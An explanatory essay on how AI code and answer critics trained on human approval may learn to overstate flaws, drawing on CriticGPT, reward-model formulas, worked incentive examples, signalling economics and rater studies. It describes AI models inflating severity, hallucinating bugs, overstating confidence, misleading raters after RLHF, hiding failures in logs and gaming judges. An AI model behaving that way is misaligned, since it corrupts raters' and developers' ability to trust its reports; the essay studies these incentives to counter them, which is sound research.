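# Why AI critics trained on human approval may overstate flaws, and how to counter it

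## What AI critics do and what it means to overstate a flaw

An AI critic is a language model that takes a task and an answer, usually written by another model, and writes a critique of the answer's flaws. AI companies show these critiques to raters, the people whose judgments guide the training of language models, and software teams have critics comment on new code before they adopt it. Developers often train critics on human approval, rewarding them more when raters accept or prefer their critiques. A critic trained this way may learn to overstate flaws by sounding surer than it should, calling small flaws serious, or reporting flaws that do not exist.

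OpenAI published a clear example in June 2024. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a critic built on GPT-4, and print several of its critiques in full. One of them concerns a small security exercise: write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. GPT-4's solution converted the path to an absolute one and used `startswith()` to check that it began with the characters `/safedir`. In its first comment CriticGPT called this check insecure, and it is. A file in a directory named `/safedir_old` has a path that begins with the same characters, so it passes. So does a symbolic link that sits inside `/safedir` and points somewhere else, because the function looks at the link's own path and never at its target. (CriticGPT recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which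 compares whole directory names. That cures the first problem but not the second.)

The rest of the critique is weaker. The solution opens the file in read mode, and if anything goes wrong it prints the error and returns nothing. CriticGPT wrote that read mode neglects uses that need writing, and that opening files "without a specific mode" could create vulnerabilities. But the exercise never asked for writing, and the code does specify a mode, `'r'`. CriticGPT also wrote that printing the error could expose "internal workings or data" and that catching every exception could lead to "undefined behavior or security risks". These objections have some merit, because an error message can reveal a path, and a caller who gets nothing back instead of a file will run into trouble later. Still, these are ordinary, minor flaws in a short function, and CriticGPT closed by writing that "these issues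 must be addressed", without distinguishing the hole in the path check from everything else.

McAleese and colleagues agree, writing in their caption that CriticGPT catches the vulnerability but also "overstates the severity of other issues", which they say it does occasionally. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), shows the same function but cuts it off after the path check, so only the sound comment appears.

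### Four faults

The weak comments mix several faults that are worth keeping apart.

Severity inflation means calling a flaw more serious than a careful, informed judge would. The comment on error printing is the clearest example, because the flaw is real but the critique ranks it too high.

A nitpick is a real but trivial complaint that does not help the rater; OpenAI calls nitpicks "small complaints that are unhelpful". If CriticGPT had only noted that the function cannot open files for writing, that would have been a nitpick. A nitpick may even be labeled correctly, but it takes up space next to points that matter.

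A hallucinated bug is a reported flaw that does not exist, such as the missing file mode. McAleese and colleagues print another critique, of an encryption program, that they say contains at least one. They do not identify it, but it is most likely a comment on the import line. CriticGPT wrote that `Cryptodome` is the preferred name for the library pycryptodome, but that name belongs to a sister package, and pycryptodome installs as `Crypto`. The critique's other complaint sounds just as expert but is correct. The program throws away the authentication tag, without which nobody can tell whether someone has tampered with the encrypted message.

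The last of the four is overstated confidence, which means stating that a flaw is real with more certainty than the critic's evidence supports. It is the hardest to see in a single critique, because the flaw may turn out to be real. If a critic is right in six comments out of ten but writes all ten as settled fact, it has overstated its confidence even in the six that are right.

Only a hallucinated bug is a false claim about the code. Severity inflation makes a real flaw seem more serious than it is, and a nitpick does this more mildly, since raising a point at all implies that it deserves attention. Overstated confidence misreports the strength of the evidence, whether or not the claim is true. These categories can overlap, because an inflated comment about a real flaw can name a specific consequence that cannot happen. The distinction still matters in practice, because anyone can check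 whether the code specifies a file mode by looking at it, but no test will settle how much a printed error message matters.

Research on current models also finds that the two kinds of error can occur separately. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) reports that models can list a broad range of plausible issues but do not reliably prioritize them as human reviewers do. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, sorted the reasons models gave for rejecting correct programs, separating nitpicks about style or speed from requirements the task never stated and from runtime errors that would not occur. In their setting, though, even an accurate nitpick did harm, because the model used it as a reason to wrongly reject the whole program.

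### Why critics exist

Companies train most language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers they rate highly. This works only as far as people can judge the answers correctly. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, point out that checking code or factual claims thoroughly takes effort and expertise, and that a model may otherwise learn to give answers that merely look good to the person checking. In one of their experiments, raters reviewed summaries that other people had written to mislead. The raters found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they could see a critic's suggestions. The suggestions helped because confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it.

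Code raises the same difficulty. The contractors McAleese and colleagues hired had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent around fifty minutes on a review, but some didn't know the libraries the code used. OpenAI says that as ChatGPT improves, its mistakes become subtler and harder for raters to spot.

Since then, the volume of code has become a second reason. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per Anthropic engineer had grown 200% in a year and that many proposed changes are skimmed rather than read closely. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they were reviewing.

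All this has an awkward side. The people who most need a critic are the ones least able to tell when it exaggerates.

### How approval training works

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT much as OpenAI trained ChatGPT. For each answer to a task, they sampled several critiques. Contractors compared the critiques side by side and scored each from 1 to 7 on a list of questions, including how good it was overall relative to the others. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

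In the usual version of this method, the reward model assigns each critique a number $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers critique A to critique B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two critiques have equal scores, raters are equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores one point higher, raters prefer it about 73% of the time. Developers choose the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable, then train the critic to raise its score. The formula has no term for whether a critique is correct, so correctness affects $r$ only as far as raters notice and care about it.

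CriticGPT is only partly a case of approval reward. Contractors had instructions to favor accurate, concise critiques, and most of the training answers contained a bug that a contractor had planted, so the contractor knew of at least one real flaw to look for. The rating form also had questions about whether the critique contained a nitpick and whether it contained a "FAKE PROBLEM", meaning a hallucinated bug, but none about whether it gave each flaw the right severity or whether its confidence was warranted. Contractors could still lower a critique's overall score for an inflated comment, but nothing on the form prompted them to.

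Critics now in use also collect a cruder signal. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Code Review*, each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users click up if the finding was useful and down if it was wrong or noisy, and Anthropic uses the counts to tune the reviewer. A single click doesn't show separately whether the bug is real and whether it is as serious as its label indicates. A user who fixes a real but minor bug marked as important may well click thumbs up.

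### A scale for severity

Measuring how much a critic overstates a flaw requires a severity scale. Saunders and colleagues had labelers grade critiques as Minor, Medium, Major or Critical, and intended each grade to be about twice as severe as the one before. Their own critic learned by imitating human critiques, not from an approval reward, but the scale applies to any critic. If a Minor flaw counts as 1, the other grades count as 2, 4 and 8, and a critique that places a flaw $n$ steps too high overstates it by a factor of $2^n$. Calling a Minor flaw Major, for example, overstates it by a factor of four. These factors are approximate, because the researchers intended the doubling but nobody measured it.

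Overstating the minor comments in the file-access critique makes the real hole a smaller share of the total weight. Suppose a careful reviewer uses the scale to grade the path check as Major and the comments on read mode and error printing as Minor. The weights are 4, 1 and 1, so the hole accounts for two thirds of the total. If the reader thinks all three are Major, the weights are 4, 4 and 4, and the hole's share drops to one third, even though CriticGPT described it equally well in both cases.

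*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), which compares language models as code reviewers, uses a similar scale. It weights critical findings at 4, high at 2, medium at 1 and low at 0.5, so raising a finding's severity by two levels again quadruples its weight. In some products the label matters even more, because it determines whether an issue is shown at all. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, the company's current code critic posts only P0 and P1 issues, the two highest priorities, on GitHub. A trivial flaw would therefore appear there only if the critic overstated its priority.

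### What overstatement costs

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for when a finding is worth showing to a person. In words, its value is

$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

A hallucinated bug has no chance of being correct, so reporting it only does harm. A nitpick is correct, but fixing it helps so little that checking it isn't worth the effort. Trębacz and colleagues note that correct comments about style can have negative value. Severity inflation exaggerates the benefit of fixing a flaw, and overstated confidence exaggerates the probability that the criticism is correct, so both mislead a reader who is deciding what to check.

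An example with invented numbers shows how much overstatement can distort a finding's apparent value. Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being correct, would save 30 minutes if it is, takes 10 minutes to check, and wastes another 20 if it is false. Its expected value is 15 − 10 − 10, or minus 5 minutes, so the reader should skip it. If the critique overstates the severity by two steps, the apparent saving rises to 120 minutes and the expected value appears to be plus 40. If it overstates the chance of being correct as 90%, the expected value appears to be plus 15. Either error would lead the reader to check a finding that isn't worth checking.

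In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89% of the developers who answered the question had checked whether AI comments were valid or relevant, and 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. The tone of the comments makes checking harder. *ConceptRM* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, describes hallucinated review comments as persuasive and authoritative, so junior developers may accept them blindly and senior developers spend considerable effort disproving them.

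Good answers can also lose marks. OpenAI acknowledges that raters sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing a hallucinated problem. If such a label is used in training, it does more harm than wasting one review, because it teaches the model to avoid something that was right. When no person checks the critic's verdict, the critic can penalize a correct answer directly. Asked only whether a program met its requirements, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of the correct programs in one of the benchmarks that Jin and Chen used and 36% in another. The test did not examine the incentives of a critic trained on human approval, so it is evidence about the harm of false criticism and not about its cause.

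False alarms may also lead people to ignore the critic. Trębacz and colleagues expect users to bypass a noisy reviewer, so they accepted a critic that misses somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) collected developers' replies to AI comments on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In one case, the critic warned that a change removed setup steps for Java and would break the build, and the developer answered that the steps had never existed. The study's title is another developer's reply. So far, though, only 4% of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues said they mostly ignored AI comments. Developers are more likely to dismiss a good warning because it appears alongside bad ones. A programmer who can see the `'r'` in the code, and reads a comment saying the file has no specific mode, has some reason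 to doubt the comment about `startswith()` as well.

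## How a reward for approval can make exaggeration pay

The argument that approval training leads critics to overstate flaws has four premises:

1. The critic has better evidence about a flaw than the rater has.
2. The rater checks only some of the critic's claims.
3. A claim that the rater doesn't check wins more approval if it sounds serious and sure.
4. Training makes the critic more likely to write whatever wins approval.

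If all four conditions hold, a critic gains some reward each time it overstates a flaw and the rater doesn't check the claim. Checking can offset that gain, so whether exaggeration is rewarded overall also depends on how often raters check and what they do when they catch an overstatement.

The critic's advantage in evidence varies from claim to claim. McAleese and colleagues expected contractors to have trouble validating critiques that make obscure claims, which is partly why they planted bugs. Planting a bug gives the contractor the advantage on that bug, but not on the critic's comments about the rest of the code. A critic without better evidence can also overstate by guessing, as long as the rater can't tell. Better evidence matters because it makes the harm avoidable, since the critic could have given the right severity but training taught it to give a different one.

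Raters leave claims unchecked because checking takes time. Language models that act as judges also skip checks, and a critic can make them skip more. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose answers to programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge. In two of the five pairings of models, the judge's verification rate fell by tens of percentage points when a critic took part. The judge summarized the critic's opinion and treated it as evidence without testing it. In the other three pairings, the judge did test the critic's opinion, and the share of wrong answers it accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than without a critic.

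The premise that raters prefer claims that sound serious and certain is the least secure, because it depends on what people like. It is plausible, since a rater who can't verify a comment may judge it by its tone, and may think that missing a serious bug is worse than reading a false warning. But a rater could as easily find alarm tiresome, and only evidence about actual raters can show which is true.

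That training raises approval is true by design. Whether accuracy falls as approval rises is a separate question, and Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, answer it for a similar case, in which an automated check hands out the reward and sometimes accepts wrong responses. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the check accepts and $q$ the share of those accepted responses that are wrong. Correct responses then make up $p(1-q)$ of the total. If training raises acceptance from 60% to 70% while the wrong share rises from 20% to 40%, correct responses fall from 48% to 42%, although the reward has gone up. Moya and colleagues prove that training produces this pattern exactly when, at some moment,

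$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change. On the left is the loss as the accepted responses get worse, and on the right the gain as more responses win acceptance.

They also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record. The same responses and rewards could occur whether every accepted response is correct or many are wrong, so no analysis of the record can distinguish the two cases. Their check never rejects a correct response, whereas human raters sometimes do, but the same difficulty applies to human approval. A developer who sees approval scores rise can't tell from the scores whether the critic has become more accurate or more alarming.

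### Selection is enough

A critic can learn to exaggerate without intending to deceive anyone. Some of the critiques it writes during training will happen to be more alarming than others. If the alarming ones score higher on average, the critic will learn to write more like them, even if it has no internal representation of the difference between a serious flaw and a trivial one.

Training on human approval can also teach a model to mislead people when its developers don't intend it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each of a model's answers. After ordinary approval training, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on question answering and 18.3% on programming, though the model did not get better at either task. The researchers call this effect unintended to distinguish it from cases where someone deliberately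 trains a model to mislead. These models wrote answers rather than critiques, but they were under the same pressure to win approval.

Selection can even do the work without any training. McAleese and colleagues added a search step to CriticGPT, which generated 28 samples for each answer and kept the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \text{length modifier} \times \text{number of highlighted passages}$$

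Suppose that one critique in twenty overstates a flaw, that the samples are independent, and that the reward model always scores an overstated critique highest. The chance that at least one of 28 samples overstates a flaw is $1 - 0.95^{28}$, or about 76%. If people read only the highest-scoring sample, about 76% of the critiques they read would overstate a flaw, compared with 5% of the critic's raw output, with no change to the critic.

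The same arithmetic favors accuracy when the reward model scores accurate critiques higher. McAleese and colleagues report that their search lowered the rate of hallucinations and nitpicks for critiques of a given length, so their reward model can't have rewarded inaccuracy as much as the one in this calculation. But selection has gone wrong in other work. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied answers that score higher with a model acting as judge without being more correct. The same pattern appeared without training, when Zhou sampled several answers to coding and math problems and kept the one the judge scored highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a winner's curse. In one pattern it describes, selecting more aggressively for high scores improves true quality at first, then reduces it beyond a threshold.

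### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows roughly how much checking it would take for honesty to earn a higher reward than exaggeration. A critic has found a minor flaw that is real with probability 0.9. It can honestly label the flaw minor or exaggerate and label it critical. The rewards are as follows.

| What the rater does | Reward if labeled minor | Reward if labeled critical |
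|---|---|---|
| Doesn't check | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Checks, and the flaw is real | 1 | 0.4 |
| Checks, and the flaw is false | −1 | −1 |

Let $c$ be the share of claims that the rater checks. The expected rewards are

$$\text{honest} = 0.3(1-c) + c\,(0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 1) = 0.3 + 0.5c$$

$$\text{inflated} = 0.7(1-c) + c\,(0.9 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 1) = 0.7 - 0.44c$$

When the rater checks 20% of claims, an honest label receives a reward of 0.40 and an inflated one receives 0.61. The rewards are equal when $0.3 + 0.5c = 0.7 - 0.44c$, which gives a checking rate of $c = 0.4/0.94$, or about 43%. Training favors the inflated label below that rate and the honest label above it.

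The threshold has a simple general form. Write $g$ for what inflation gains when the rater doesn't check, here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and $\ell$ for what it loses on average when the rater does, here 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54. Inflation pays as long as

$$c < \frac{g}{g + \ell}$$

The penalty for a false flaw doesn't appear in this formula because the critic incurs the same penalty under either label. Raising it from 1 to 10 would discourage the critic from reporting doubtful flaws, but not from calling a real minor flaw critical.

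The formula also depends on what a check establishes. Suppose the rater confirms only that the flaw exists and gives a reward of 1 for it whatever the label. Then inflation loses nothing when the rater checks, so $\ell$ is zero and inflation raises the expected reward at every checking rate below 100%. This is a realistic worry because a rater can often confirm a flaw by running the code but must judge its severity. Doubtful flaws also need more checking. If the flaw is real with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, $\ell$ falls to 0.3 and the threshold rises to 57%, because a checked flaw that turns out to be false gets the same reward under both labels, and inflation can lose reward only when the flaw is real.

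The critic can also be rewarded for hallucinated bugs. When the rater checks 20% of claims, a made-up flaw labeled critical earns an average of 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. That is nearly as much as the 0.40 for honestly reporting a real minor flaw, and more than the critic would get for writing nothing, if that earns zero. Overstating confidence works the same way as inflating severity, except that the critic calls a possible flaw certain instead of calling a minor flaw critical.

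### What economics adds

Economists have long studied advisers who gain when others believe them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The receiver can't check the message, and the sender faces no direct penalty for sending a misleading one. In the model, the sender reveals only which of several broad ranges the truth lies in, and communication is more informative when their preferences are closer.

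In a standard special case, a flaw's true severity $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The reader wants to give it attention $t$, the adviser wants the reader to give it $t + b$, and each loses the square of the distance between the attention given and the attention they want. If the reader believed exact numbers, the adviser would add $b$ to every one, the reader would learn to subtract it, and exact numbers would stop being informative. Broad labels can still be informative. With $b = 0.1$, the adviser can credibly say "low" for flaws below 0.3 and "high" for the rest, and the reader responds with the average of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. For a flaw at exactly 0.3, the adviser wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the labels. It prefers "low" for milder flaws and "high" for worse ones, so it never gains by using the wrong label.

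$N$ labels can have different meanings only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$. A four-grade scale, like the one Saunders and colleagues used, therefore needs a bias of less than 1/24, or about 4% of the whole range. With a bias of 0.25 or more, no two labels can have different meanings.

But Crawford and Sobel's receiver understands the sender's bias and is never fooled on average. The bias instead makes the sender's messages less detailed. Their framework also can't easily explain exaggeration, because when messages carry no penalty, words have no fixed meaning to exaggerate. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, gives messages a literal meaning and penalizes lies, with the penalty rising faster and faster as the lie grows. One possible source of the penalty is an audit that sometimes catches the liar, as with tax returns. This makes the setting more like that of a critic whose rater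 sometimes checks its claims.

In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost every sender claims more than the truth, even though lying carries a penalty and the receiver knows about the inflation and corrects for it. A receiver who expects inflation would also discount an honest claim, so an honest sender would seem to have something less important to report than it really has. The receiver can still tell senders with low values apart, because each inflates by a predictable amount, but all senders above some cutoff make the highest possible claim. As the penalty for lying shrinks, more senders make that claim. On a severity scale, this would mean that "critical" covers everything from fairly bad upward.

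Side-by-side comparison could also push critics to exaggerate, even though they gain nothing if they all inflate equally, because only the differences between scores matter. If three of four critiques of the same code exaggerate, the fourth may look as though it found less.

Kartik also considers receivers who might be credulous. If the receiver might take a claim at face value and act on it, the sender has a direct reason to claim more than it believes. This case may describe critics better than the one with sophisticated receivers. A contractor who sees a critic's work for the first time doesn't know how much that critic usually exaggerates, and may never find out.

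Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, study a source that aims to look reliable. A company advertises how accurate its AI model is, but the model may be less accurate on the topic a user cares about. The user starts with an opinion, reads the model's answer, sometimes checks it, and judges whether the model is as good as advertised. A reliable model puts more weight on its own evidence and less on the user's opinion, so its answers tend to be farther from that opinion. A less reliable model can imitate it by moving its answers farther away too.

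Cheng and Reshidi prove that when the user is equally likely to check any answer, the company's best policy is to stretch each answer's distance from the user's opinion by a constant factor greater than one. More checking reduces this exaggeration but never removes it. In one of their numerical cases, the advertised model puts 97% of the weight on its own evidence, while the actual model puts 30%. Their formulas give a factor of 1.80 when the user never checks, 1.19 when the user checks a quarter of the answers, and 1.06 when the user checks them all.

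The direction can reverse if the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones. The user then rarely checks answers near their own opinion, so the company does best by shading some of them toward that opinion. In an example with the same two models, the probability that the user checks an answer rises from zero for an unsurprising answer toward 25% for a very surprising one. The best policy shades about 85% of answers toward the user's view and still exaggerates the most surprising ones.

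Their model differs from a critic's situation in several ways. The company in the model gains nothing from alarm itself, and "exaggeration" means moving away from the user's opinion in either direction, so a user who expected a catastrophe would hear that the flaw was smaller than it is. The company also chooses its policy in advance, and the user knows that policy and reasons correctly about it. Nobody chooses a critic's habits that way, and raters don't know them. The result therefore gives a reason to doubt that checking a fixed share of claims would make a critic honest, but it doesn't show that critics will call minor flaws critical.

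That may seem to conflict with the worked example, where checking 43% of claims is enough. Part of the difference is the size of the step. The critic in the example must jump from minor to critical, and loses a lot if the rater checks. A critic that can overstate by a small amount has less to fear. Suppose that overstating by $x$ gains $gx$ when the rater doesn't check and costs $\ell x^2$ when the rater does. The best choice for the critic is

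$$x = \frac{(1-c)\,g}{2c\,\ell}$$

which is above zero at every checking rate below 100%. Regular checks might therefore stop a critic from mislabeling a minor flaw as critical and still leave it writing "will" where its evidence supports "could".

### When the argument fails

The argument fails if raters discount alarming claims. In the worked example, with 20% of claims checked, exaggerating stops benefiting the critic once an unchecked "critical" label earns less than 0.435 instead of 0.7. But a rater who mentally lowers every stated severity by one grade, like Kartik's receiver, also penalizes the honest critic. The discount removes the incentive to exaggerate only if a critique that calls a flaw grave without support gets no more credit than one that calls it minor.

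*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that the behavior training favors can depend on how suspicious the rater is. In one example, an AI agent installs software, and the rater sees only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so when the log doesn't mention a component, the agent may have skipped it or may have tried, failed and hidden the failure. Training favors hiding failures if the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, but a suspicious enough rater removes that incentive. But in another example, where a successful installation leaves no message by default, a rater who distrusts missing messages leads the agent to produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

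Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation, in which the agent raises its score by making raters overestimate how well it did. In the second, overjustification, the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They prove that if what happened determines what the rater sees, then behavior that looks best to raters but isn't must show at least one of these faults compared with the behavior that is best. For a critic, severity inflation resembles deceptive inflation. A rater who distrusts short critiques might cause overjustification, with the critic writing pages of justification for a one-line comment.

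Raters can also remove the incentive to exaggerate by checking severe claims more often than mild ones. With the numbers from the worked example, a rater who checks 20% of the claims labeled minor must check more than 68% of those labeled critical for exaggeration to earn less than honesty. A rater who never checks minor claims must check more than 91%. Checking minor claims helps because an accurately labeled minor flaw earns 1 when the rater confirms it, but only 0.3 when the rater takes it on trust.

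Telling raters to punish nitpicks has a less certain effect. If raters recognize a trivial complaint even when the critic calls it critical, the instruction lowers the reward for inflation. If they go by the label, it makes inflation more rewarding relative to honesty. Suppose an unchecked comment labeled minor now gets a reward of 0 instead of 0.3. With 20% of claims checked, the honest report's reward falls from 0.40 to 0.16 while the inflated one still gets 0.61, so the critic has more reason than before to present the nitpick as serious.

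Developers can also limit what a critic can do. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model both to solve math problems and to criticize the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the share that rejected it. In early runs, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge was biased toward longer text. When critiques were limited to at most 150 words, the judge stayed accurate for much longer than without a critic, and the solver reached a higher peak accuracy. However, the limit sometimes kept the critic from explaining a point fully. The experiment didn't test human approval, since the judge was a language model and the critic was rewarded for getting solutions rejected. It does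 show that a critic with an incentive to exaggerate can still be useful when developers limit what it can do.

If raters prefer mild critiques, the reward can favor understatement instead. Suppose a flaw is critical, and an unchecked claim receives 0.7 when the critic calls the flaw minor and 0.3 when it calls it critical. If a check still gives 1 for the right label and 0.4 for the wrong one, and 20% of claims are checked, the honest label receives 0.44 on average and the understated one receives 0.64. Raters might prefer mild critiques when they wrote the code themselves or want to finish quickly. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) includes a test environment where a model can exploit the reward by going easy on its own output. The exploits include leaving out the critique and following a criticism immediately with a reassurance that the answer is valid.

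Checking severe claims heavily can lead a critic to understate flaws even when raters don't prefer mild criticism. Suppose the critic suspects a critical flaw that is real with probability 0.6, and an unchecked claim earns 0.5 under either label. The rater checks 80% of the claims labeled critical and 10% of those labeled minor, and the rewards for checked claims are the same as before. Honestly calling the flaw critical earns 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.26. Calling it minor earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4), or about 0.43, because the claim has a fair chance of failing a check and the minor label usually avoids one. Cheng and Reshidi's source shades its answers toward the user's view for the same reason, to avoid scrutiny. A developer who skips comments labeled minor would then miss a flaw that is more likely than not to be real and critical.

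## Whether human raters reward overstated critiques

An ideal test of whether raters prefer severe, confident critiques would show them two that report the same flaw with the same evidence, one in measured language and one in alarmed language. The closest experiments either changed the tone of ordinary answers or showed people an AI's criticism and measured how much their judgments changed. They give fairly good evidence that people miss more errors when the wording is confident, but much weaker evidence that raters prefer severe critiques.

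### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had several language models answer how-to questions, summarize news articles and write product descriptions. Using hidden instructions, they told the models to write some answers cautiously and uncertainly and others authoritatively and persuasively, and they didn't specify a tone for the rest. Paid online raters, who were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers also marked a subset of the answers themselves and treated their marks as an expert standard.

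| Tone of the answers | Factual errors marked by raters | Factual errors marked by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Experts found the most errors in the assertive answers, while raters found the fewest there. Raters marked errors in cautious answers at 57% of the experts' rate, but in assertive ones at only 9%. That is far below the 43% checking rate at which honesty became the better strategy in the earlier worked example, though a rater can check a claim without catching the error in it.

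The exact figures deserve some caution. The experts marked 300 answers across five writing styles, so each of their rates is based on fewer than 20 errors. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so they differed in content as well as tone.

Raters can miss an error in an answer without liking the answer, so Hosking and colleagues had a separate group score overall quality. Answers that seemed more assertive got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious answers scored worst. The researchers could not tell whether assertiveness raised the scores or whether good answers came across as more assertive. In another part of the study, a factual error lowered an answer's overall score much less than a refusal to answer did, which suggests that raters penalize errors only weakly when judging overall quality.

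Raters' general impression of an answer also affects how they judge its details. When the researchers paired a question with an answer written for a different question, raters marked more factual errors in that answer, although its facts were no worse. If a good impression has the opposite effect, then when a critique opens with an impressive catch, as CriticGPT's critique of the file-access function did, raters may judge its remaining comments more leniently.

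*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of confidence more cleanly, but it tested reward models, not people. The researchers took two copies of the same answer, added a stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other, and had reward models score both. All the reward models tested tended to score the more confident copy higher, even when the answer was poor. The size of the bias varied between models, and it was weaker without an instruction asking for a confidence score.

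Language models trained with such rewards also stated more confidence. Their stated confidence was spread across the scale before reinforcement learning, and most of it was near the top afterward. When Leng and colleagues ran standard training themselves, accuracy generally improved, but stated confidence matched accuracy less closely.

This doesn't show that people prefer high confidence scores. Such scores are rare in reward models' training data, so the models' preference for them probably comes from something related, such as assertive phrasing. But a critic learns from the reward model's scores, so a bias in those scores is enough to push it toward overconfidence even if the raters are neutral.

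Leng and colleagues also tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer with the confidence statement removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and an answer that scores one point below average loses 0.8. Both remedies improved calibration while keeping accuracy about the same or better. But the formula relies on $\hat r$ to identify good work, so if the reward model overrates alarming critiques, the formula would further reward a critic for stating high confidence in them.

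### What raters do with a critic's suggestions

The 2022 assistance experiment by Saunders and colleagues directly measured how a critic changes raters' judgments. Raters read a summary of a passage on some topic and listed as many flaws as they could. The summary came from a language model, from a person doing the task honestly, or from a person who had planted a subtle flaw. Raters worked on each kind of summary with or without help, and a different rater handled each of these six conditions for each question. Those with help saw up to eight distinct critiques written by a model, each with the model's own estimate of how helpful it was. Raters could copy a critique into their list with one click, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

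Raters without help found a flaw in 54% of the model-written summaries and gave them an average score of 5.6 out of 7. Raters with help found a flaw in 78% and gave an average score of 4.9. With help, raters found more flaws at every level of severity, but the largest increase was in minor ones.

These numbers could mean that the critic helped people find real flaws or that it persuaded them to mark down good work, as Saunders and colleagues point out. A valid critique of a poor answer and a misleading critique of a good answer look the same in the data. Misleading critiques are a practical concern here because the critic had to produce critiques even when a summary was perfect.

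To tell the two apart, the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries which of the raters' critiques were valid. The writers accepted 71% of critiques from raters with help and 73% from raters without, so seeing the critic's suggestions barely lowered the raters' standard. Raters with help also listed more valid critiques, 0.96 per summary compared with 0.62.

This is good evidence against the strongest form of the worry, but it doesn't settle the question. If 71% of the critiques were valid and there were 0.96 valid ones per summary, there were also about 0.39 invalid ones per summary, compared with about 0.23 without help. The number of invalid critiques therefore rose by roughly the same proportion as the number of valid ones. The check also covered only summaries with a planted flaw, but persuasion would do the most harm when a summary has nothing wrong with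 it.

The check also did not test whether raters had judged severity correctly. The only hint is that they graded most of the additional flaws as minor, which suggests that they could accept a suggested flaw without treating it as serious. But this critic was not rewarded for human approval, so it had not been trained to make flaws seem more serious to raters.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues tested a harder case by running CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers.

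The two figures cover different sets of answers, so the 18-percentage-point difference between them is not a measure of hidden errors. The 24% counts only answers in which the critic had reported something. Suppose 6% of all the "flawless" answers have a problem that any second reviewer would notice, and the critic reports a problem in a quarter of the answers, including all of the bad ones. Then 6 of every 25 reported answers, or 24%, would be marked down even if no reviewer read the critique. The critic would still be useful for choosing which answers to check again, but its critiques would not have helped reviewers notice problems they would otherwise have missed.

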